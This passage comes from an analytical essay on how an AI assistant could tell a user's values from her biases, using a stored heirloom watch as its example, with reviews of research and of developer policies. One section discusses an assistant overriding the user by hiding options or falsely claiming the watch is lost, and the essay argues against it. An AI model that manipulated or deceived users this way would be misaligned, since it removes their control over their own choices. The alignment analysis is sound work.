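Language models have read much of the material that those few labels were supposed to make usable, so they partly test the optimistic scenario. They are good at guessing what others think. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned at different depths, some of which anticipated what the player expected them to do. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human players.

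Their performance can be fragile, though. The best models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but do worse after simple changes to the wording, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The book also describes research on two small models. Their internal representation of a story's facts stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, but their representation of a character's beliefs was sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter. Performance is also uneven in models that work with images. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on taking another person's visual perspective and on seeing intentions in moving triangles, and no single model came closest to typical adults on both tasks.

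In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside models doing the false-belief task, in which a character leaves the room, somebody moves an object, and the model has to say where she will look for it. They found one group of components in the middle of the network that registers whether her belief still matches the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. The first group did the same job for an out-of-date photograph and for a copied list in a computer program. When the researchers added the activity that marks an out-of-date photograph to the first group during a belief story, it shifted the model's answer at least as strongly as the activity from belief stories did.

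Someone who had tested the model only on stories about people would probably have labeled those components "beliefs about other minds". The label would have been wrong, even though it fitted all of that person's data. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have machinery specifically for beliefs.

Ana's assistant has to tell preferences from biases, which takes more than tracking beliefs. Older models such as GPT-4o tended to overestimate how rational people are. When they inferred people's preferences from their choices, their answers closely matched those of human judges, who overestimate one another's rationality in much the same way. A model with this tendency would be inclined to classify Ana's preference as a value. Some older models were also not sensitive enough to details that change a judgment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports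 that people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. Descriptions of an original and its duplicate may likewise differ by only a few words.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how language models judge someone who prefers an original to a perfect duplicate. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues) found that GPT-3 relied more on what a thing is for than on its appearance when judging whether an operation had turned a chicken into a worm, but that study concerns kinds of things, not individual objects with a history.

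The closest recent evidence is about ownership, which also depends on an object's history. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants in 42 disputes. On average, a model's answers were about as similar to a person's as two people's answers were to each other (0.698 and 0.700 on a scale where 1 means identical). But the models' answers were much more similar to one another (0.829), and they often agreed where people were divided. In a dispute over a sword that one person had forged from another's iron, one group of people gave the maker about 14 points and a larger group gave about 70. The models' answers converged on 70. When a couple disputed a shared tent, one group gave the original buyer about 51 points and another gave all 100, while the models' answers converged on 70.

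These results favor the optimistic scenario in cases where people agree. If people disagree about whether an attachment like Ana's is a value, a model has no single human verdict to learn, and may instead learn one side's view or a compromise that hardly anyone holds.

A correct verdict might not change what the assistant does, either. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models as planners for household robots. In one scenario, the robot is clearing out a storage area when the owner stops to look through a box of mementos. When told to put first a value that conflicted with their usual priorities, the models chose the wrong action about 80 percent of the time.

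### Preferences as an interpretation

Armstrong's view that attributing preferences means taking a stance, not discovering a fact, develops an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes Dennett's *intentional stance* toward an object treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for predicting who will win a game of Go against the program AlphaZero, but the *physical stance*, which means applying the laws of physics, is better for predicting the path of a planet.

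Armstrong's preference stance also allows for irrational agents. He thinks people adopt it toward one another through empathy, using their own minds as a model. This makes some very complicated explanations feel simple. "Thor is angry" is an easy explanation of thunder for anyone with a human brain, but written out in full it would be far more complex than the theory of electromagnetism. A machine without a human brain could watch every video feed in the world, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

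In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Even with complete white-box knowledge, this interpreter needs principles for assigning beliefs, desires and meanings. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that fitting a person's behavior isn't enough, because perverse combinations of beliefs and desires fit it too. An interpreter must also favor attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. For example, we should presume that a man wants a long life, and not that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants one that lasts an even number of weeks. An interpreter has to start from such a presumption, though evidence can override it.

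For Lewis, these principles are part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. An interpreter who decided that Ben wants coffee but is perfectly incompetent at getting it would have misunderstood what wanting is. If Lewis is right, the concept of desire already includes the assumption that rules out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong could accept nearly all of this and add that a program doesn't have the concept until someone supplies it.

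Lewis's principle also seems to imply the usual verdicts on the two disputed kinds of bid. It isn't reasonable to want to pay more for chocolate because a wheel stopped at a high number, so the wheel's effect on the bid is a bias. A daughter's wish to keep the watch her father wore every day seems reasonable, so Ana's preference is a value unless something else counts against it.

But interpreters differ about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. An interpreter might think it reasonable for Ana to want the comfort an object gives her, but not to want the object itself when another would comfort her equally well. That interpreter could apply Lewis's principle just as carefully and conclude that Ana is biased.

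## Who should choose the assumptions

Interpreters may disagree about whether it is reasonable to want the watch itself or only the comfort it brings, and we can't settle that disagreement from Ana's bids. Her assistant still has to act on somebody's view, and people often choose one without noticing. A programmer makes such a choice by adopting noisy rationality because it is the usual model, or by leaving out provenance to save computing time.

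### How much judgments of rationality vary

Who chooses the assumptions would matter little if everyone chose the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests some shared normative assumptions, but they also cite evidence of disagreement.

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior. American adults tended to mention the person's character, while Indian adults tended to mention the circumstances. Miller traced this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in knowledge or reasoning ability. The evidence is indirect, because explaining behavior isn't the same as judging whether it is rational. Still, an observer who looks for character may see Ana as sentimental, while one who looks for circumstances may think she is acting as bereaved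 daughters usually do.

People within one culture also disagree, and the best-known example is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose what each ticket pays. You face two such choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
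| First choice, risky option | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage thought this was a mistake. He argued that tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect your decision, because within each choice they pay the same whichever option you take. The other eleven tickets are identical in both choices. Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably give up something for certainty, which only the first choice offers.

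Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to settle the matter in 1974 by asking people to reflect. Participants chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. According to Mongin (2019), 17 of the 29 participants sided with Allais at the end. In a further experiment, new participants rated the arguments before making any choice. Their ratings tended to favor Allais, but their choices clearly followed Savage. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no conclusion.

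Twenty-nine people are too few to show how many of us agree with Allais, but the experiments show that some people keep their view after reading the case against it. Others changed theirs, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that these people contradicted their own earlier judgment of what was rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig on the order of survey questions to show that people's assessments of their own values vary. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the experiments, from 1947. When asked about labor unions first, 23 percent of Americans said that unions should be free to contribute to political campaigns, but only 16 percent said so when asked about businesses first. Support for contributions by businesses rose from 14 to 24 percent when that question came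 second. Schuman and Ludwig proposed that the second question reminded people to be fair, so they adjusted their answer toward the one they had just given.

Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 and found the effect again in several countries. In Britain, support for contributions by businesses rose from 19.8 to 25.0 percent when the question about unions came first. People with more education were no less susceptible.

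These figures compare different groups of people, so they don't show anyone changing her mind, and they concern political opinions, not attachments. But if the groups were alike to begin with, some people's answers must have depended on the order of the questions. The assistant could have the same effect on Ana. If it first asks whether she would accept an identical toaster, she may feel that she should accept an identical watch to be consistent, but if it first asks about her father, she may feel disloyal accepting one.

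Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition of someone's behavior also contains information about the culture, personality and past of whoever makes the decomposition. This is a reason to ask who should make it.

### Ana herself

Ana owns the watch, pays for the shipment and bears most of the loss if the assistant gets it wrong. She would probably say she values the fact that her father wore it, and tell the assistant to spend the extra 30 euros. She would have the same authority as anyone deciding a private matter.

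Ana has the right to decide what happens to the watch even if her verdict on herself depends on how the assistant puts the question, as the evidence on question order suggests it may. We let people choose their spouses without first testing whether they are good at it. But her right to decide doesn't make her account of her own reward function true. If the assistant only needs to know what to do with one watch, it can follow her decision without classifying her preference as a bias or a value. It does need to classify it when she hasn't decided, for instance if the storage room floods while she is on a plane and there is time to save only one shelf.

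Asking Ana about general rules would make her verdict less dependent on a single question. On Mongin's reading of Allais, a rational person chooses according to general rules she is prepared to defend. An experimenter can test this by letting people choose, showing them some rules, asking which ones they endorse, and letting them choose again. Anyone who endorses a rule but persistently breaks it is irrational by her own standard. Ana might consider the rules "keep what belonged to my parents" and "never pay extra for a difference I can't detect". If she endorses only the first and still refuses the duplicate, her refusal is at least considered.

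This procedure gives some power to whoever writes and explains the list of rules. In an early experiment of this type, Kenneth MacCrimmon interviewed business people about their choices, and by the end more of them agreed with Savage's principle. Slovic and Tversky suspected that participants may hear an interviewer's explanation of a rule as an argument for it, so they left out the interview. An assistant that talks Ana through her options every day would have far more opportunity to persuade her.

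### Experts on judgment and decision

When Savage himself first saw Allais's puzzle, he chose as Allais had predicted. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount that he then worked through it again and convinced himself that he had made an error. His case shows how expertise can help. Someone who knows decision theory or the research on biases can notice mistakes that other people make all their lives, and those people may be glad to be corrected.

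But Allais was an expert too, and he thought there was nothing to correct. Deciding which experts to trust requires a standard of rationality, which is what the experts were supposed to provide. Allais put his own questions mainly to decision theorists because he assumed they were rational, and Mongin admits that those who mocked Allais for this had a point.

A further difficulty is that decision theory offers little guidance on Ana's case. The theory that Savage defended requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and Ana's are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A decision theorist would therefore probably not object to Ana's preference. A psychologist who studies essentialism might call it a bias, but perhaps only in the sense of a consistent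 leaning.

It also matters that Savage corrected himself. He knew the reasons for his first choice and could tell that they no longer moved him. An economist who declares that Ana "really" wants the cheaper watch doesn't have that access to her reasons. A defender of expertise could accept this and give experts authority only over Ana's beliefs. They could tell her that steel retains nothing of its owner's character and, if the research bears this out, that many people overestimate how much they will miss a lost possession. Ana would then decide what to do in light of those beliefs.

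### The developer

The developer has the advantage of already choosing the assumptions, and its authority to do so comes from its responsibility for the product. It can write the assumptions down, apply them consistently to millions of users and revise them when they cause harm.

The company that chooses the assumptions may also profit from them. Suppose a storage company runs Ana's assistant for a flat fee and pays for protection itself. It saves 30 euros whenever the assistant classifies an attachment as a bias and substitutes a duplicate, or 300,000 euros across ten thousand heirlooms. An auction house that gave the assistant away and earned 10 percent on every sale would have the opposite interest. It would earn 10 euros when Ana buys the original and 4 when she buys the duplicate, so it would gain by treating her attachment as a deep value and perhaps by encouraging it. Each company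 could sincerely hold a respectable theory of what people value, and nothing in Ana's behavior would refute it.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's commitment to optimize its models' answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment excludes plain exploitation, but it can't settle Ana's case. If her preference is a bias, replacing the watch benefits her by 30 euros, and a company that profits from the replacement can still keep its promise.

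A model might also favor its maker without being instructed to. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how loyalty to the AI company Anthropic will affect its model Claude when users want to compare it with competitors. The same question would apply to an assistant built by a company that sells duplicates.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's general policy is to let users decide within limits. It says that training models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instead, it sets a few hard rules, mostly against serious harm, and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. If Ana explicitly told such a model to keep the watch, her instruction would override a default of replacing things when that is cheaper.

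Ana's case is harder if she has given no instruction. OpenAI lets context alone change some defaults, such as tone and style, but requires an explicit instruction to change others, such as truthfulness. If context could change a default of replacing cheap things, Ana's refusal of the watchmaker's offer might be enough to exempt her watch. Otherwise she would have to ask for the exemption explicitly, and she may not know that she needs to.

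In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to weigh more considerations. Claude should respect users' right to decide about things "within their own life and purview", and also care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug that way. This suggests that an assistant may tell Ana it thinks the 30 euros are poorly spent, but should then ship the watch.

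The same document warns against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, but it also accepts people's reliance on Claude when they would endorse that reliance on reflection. To apply this to Ana, someone has to predict what she would think on reflection. If the assistant expects her to conclude that she was being silly, the two pieces of guidance conflict.

Claude usually gives more trust to a business that builds a product on it than to the product's users. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow even odd instructions from a business if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. They also say that users have some entitlements no business can override. A storage company's rule to replace whatever is cheaper to replace has an obvious commercial reason. Whether applying the rule to Ana's watch would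 harm her depends on whether she values provenance. That is the question in dispute, so Claude can't apply the guidance to her case until someone has answered it.

Both companies lean toward treating what users choose as what they want, a normative assumption that favors account A. This seems sensible for a company that knows little about each user. OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to make such assumptions unnecessary. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but doesn't by itself determine which trade-offs between values to make. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports a similar conclusion about Ana.

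The companies decide what goes into these documents. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of its staff approves the final version. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic had help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic also lists several Claude models among the contributors. According to Lawfare, the constitution's significance will depend partly on who else may help shape it.

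### The community and the assistant's job

Perhaps no individual or company should choose the assumptions, because standards of rationality belong to communities. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mostly act by completing familiar patterns, as if asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one. On this theory, people are rational when they meet the standards of justification that their community has developed and enforces. Those standards differ even between academic disciplines, with some preferring logical argument and others narrative.

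If they are right, "he wore it every day" is a good reason to keep a watch wherever people accept it as one. Ana's neighbors would probably accept it, and their authority would come from having taught her what counts as a reason.

But Ana is moving abroad, and her new neighbors may have other standards. In the study by Gjersoe and colleagues, Americans put a much larger premium on a celebrity's sweater than Indians did. Family heirlooms may well follow a different pattern, but it would be strange if her father's watch changed in value to Ana when she crossed a border. On account C, the people closest to her laughed at sentiment, and an assistant that adopted their standards would make permanent the bias that hides what she values. Leibo and colleagues deny that people simply conform, and observe that individuals belong to several overlapping communities, sometimes within a day. This makes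 their theory more believable but less useful to the assistant, which would have to pick one of Ana's communities.

A community may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on what Ana wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their social roles rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that a reward function can leave out much of what matters to a person, because people's preferences change, differ between contexts and may conflict, and because people construct them from their reasons and values.

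Ana's assistant looks after other people's belongings, which is an old job with familiar rules. A cloakroom attendant who gives you a matching coat instead of your own has done the job badly, even if you never notice and the new coat is in better condition. The attendant doesn't need to know why you want your own coat. A similar rule, that owners get back the same item they handed over, would protect Ana's watch whether her attachment to it is a value or a bias.

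But accepted rules differ from job to job. An insurer that pays for an equivalent item, for example, follows a rule that gives provenance no weight. Ana's assistant stores, insures and replaces things, so the parties would have to decide which rule applies to the watch. Storage companies, insurers and owners would all have a say, and each would have their own interests. Even so, they would be disagreeing about the terms of a service, which people know how to negotiate, and they could compromise without agreeing about Ana's mind.

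### A public process

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task in aligning AI with human values is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. A public process could help choose such principles. For example, people could vote on what assistants should do with inherited things when the owner hasn't said, and the result would have authority because the people living under the rule had a fair part in making it. It would make no sense for them to vote on whether Ana values provenance, since they have never met her.

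Voters would probably choose to keep the original. The burning-house survey that Vu Ngoc reports suggests many of them would recognize Ana's position. People who don't care about heirlooms would then pay for some unnecessary shipments until they changed the setting. That is a smaller imposition than losing a watch for good, at least to anyone who thinks the loss could matter.

OpenAI has tried something like this on a modest scale. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

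The researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also says that proposals to change rules higher in the hierarchy of instructions are less likely to succeed. The public therefore influenced the Model Spec, but the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions.

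Much of the work was interpreting the answers. The team tried an automated method, which proposed changes and kept those that brought the reasoning model's rankings closer to people's. A researcher also read the responses and proposed changes. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, along with the fact that participants had to read English and judged each case without weighing one principle against another.

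A larger exercise could fix some of these problems, but a single default would still leave many people dissatisfied. OpenAI acknowledges this and suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. Someone would then have to work out which default suits Ana or ask her.

### How judging Ana irrational rewards taking control

The assistant has to do something while people argue about the assumptions. Letting it act on its best estimate of what Ana values can go badly, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain in an appendix to their paper.

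They imagine an agent that can either leave a person alone or *override* her, which means changing how she behaves. The methods might be as mild as manipulative advertising or as extreme as drugs and coercive brain surgery. Let *R* be her reward function and π her policy. If the agent leaves her alone, she gets *V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>π</sup>, the total reward that her own policy can expect to collect. If it overrides her, it can make her follow the best policy for any reward function it likes, including *R* itself, in which case she gets *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>. Unless she is already fully rational,

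*V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>π</sup> < *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>,

and the agent expects to do better by taking over. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't obey her blindly. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument.

The more firmly the assistant believes that Ana is biased, the more it expects to gain by not letting her choose. With Ana's figures, suppose it is sure of account B, on which she doesn't value provenance. If she chooses for herself, she pays 30 euros extra to keep the original and ends up with 10 euros' worth. If the assistant makes sure that she takes the duplicate, perhaps by hiding the shipping option or telling her that the original is lost, she ends up with 40. If it instead gives account A a probability of *q*, as in the earlier regret table, the expected gain from taking control is 30 − 60*q* euros, which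 is 24 euros at *q* = 0.1.

Even a fully rational person isn't safe. An agent that changes what someone pursues may consider it slightly possible that the new goal, *R*′, is now what she truly wants. If it gives this a probability of ε, and π′ is the best policy for *R*′, the expected reward from overriding her is

ε*V*\*<sub>*R*′</sub> + (1 − ε)*V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>π′</sup>.

The agent gets to choose *R*′, so she can look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and requires little sacrifice by her present standards. Suppose that, by those standards, Ana would get 70 euros' worth of satisfaction if left alone and 65 after the change, and ε is 1 percent. The change looks worthwhile once she would get more than 565 euros' worth of satisfaction by her new standards. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs a tiny probability. Their model limits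 the reward for any single step, but enough steps could still add up to a large total.

Under the paper's definition, an action overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior leads to high regret. If account B is correct, hiding the shipping option reduces Ana's regret, so by this definition it is a kind of help. An agent that could have made her rational but left her biased would be overriding her. The definition therefore doesn't support the judgment we would like to make, that hiding the option is manipulation whatever Ana values. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize the problem and remark that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

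It is safer to forbid the assistant to take over, whatever it concludes about Ana's reward function, than to add making her own decisions to the things she values. If she minds being overruled as much as losing 35 euros, that addition makes taking control a net loss of 5 euros for her, even on account B. But a program that has already classified her love of the watch as a bias could classify her love of deciding for herself as another. The prohibition is also a normative assumption, but people who disagree about heirlooms can agree on it.

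### Asking, disclosing and keeping the original

Asking Ana is the simplest option, and developers recommend it for cases like hers. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants a model to consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity, as there clearly is about replacing the watch.

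Asking her assumes either that her answer is good evidence of what she values or that she is entitled to decide even if she doesn't understand herself. Under the first assumption, the assistant should worry about the order and wording of its questions. The second is easier to defend, and it suggests asking what she wants done instead of why. The assistant could tell her, without mentioning bias, that shipping the watch costs 30 euros more than having the duplicate waiting, and ask which she prefers.

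Asking Ana has drawbacks. She may own hundreds of things and won't want to answer a question about each one, so she might prefer to mark a few shelves as irreplaceable. The question itself may also trouble her if giving up the watch would feel like a betrayal. But an assistant that didn't ask for this reason would have to be very sure of its assumptions about her.

Disclosure, in which the assistant makes the substitution and tells her about it, is a weaker safeguard. If it tells her beforehand and lets her object, this is nearly the same as asking, except that her silence counts as consent. If it tells her afterwards, she can correct how it handles her other belongings but can't recover the watch.

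The assumption behind disclosure is that Ana has an interest in the truth about her possessions beyond how she feels about them. If she wanted only the comfort of believing that the watch was her father's, an assistant that maximized her comfort would keep the substitution secret and would have a reason to prevent her from finding out. Anyone who finds this repellent thinks either that Ana values the truth for its own sake or that an assistant owes it to her even if she doesn't. Disclosure is also useful whatever Ana wants, because when a storage company has to report every substitution, outsiders can notice if its assistant classifies many preferences as biases and hardly any as values.

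The remaining option is to postpone any irreversible replacement. OpenAI's guidance on side effects includes minimizing irreversible actions and favoring reversible approaches, while balancing this against finishing the task quickly and well. For Ana, the assistant could have the duplicate waiting at her new address and leave the original with a relative until she decides.

Delay is worth paying for only if something could change the decision. Suppose the assistant gives account A a probability of 0.4, so substituting now looks slightly better and is worth 40 euros. Keeping both options open for a month costs 3 euros, and at the end Ana will answer a question. If the assistant treats her answer as decisive and accurate, waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 − 3 = 49 euros, which is better than substituting now. If it treats her answer as more behavior that fits both accounts,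 it will substitute the duplicate anyway and waste the 3 euros. The case for waiting therefore assumes that her answer, or a rule the public agrees on in the meantime, can change the assistant's decision.

Calling the replacement irreversible also assumes that the watch's history is part of what the assistant would have to restore. If only present physical properties matter, throwing away the original is easy to reverse, because the watchmaker can make another just like it. So a rule against irreversible actions won't protect the watch if the assistant's description of the world leaves out that history. Programmers who want the rule to work need to record that Ana's father wore this watch, even if they believe her attachment to it is a mistake.
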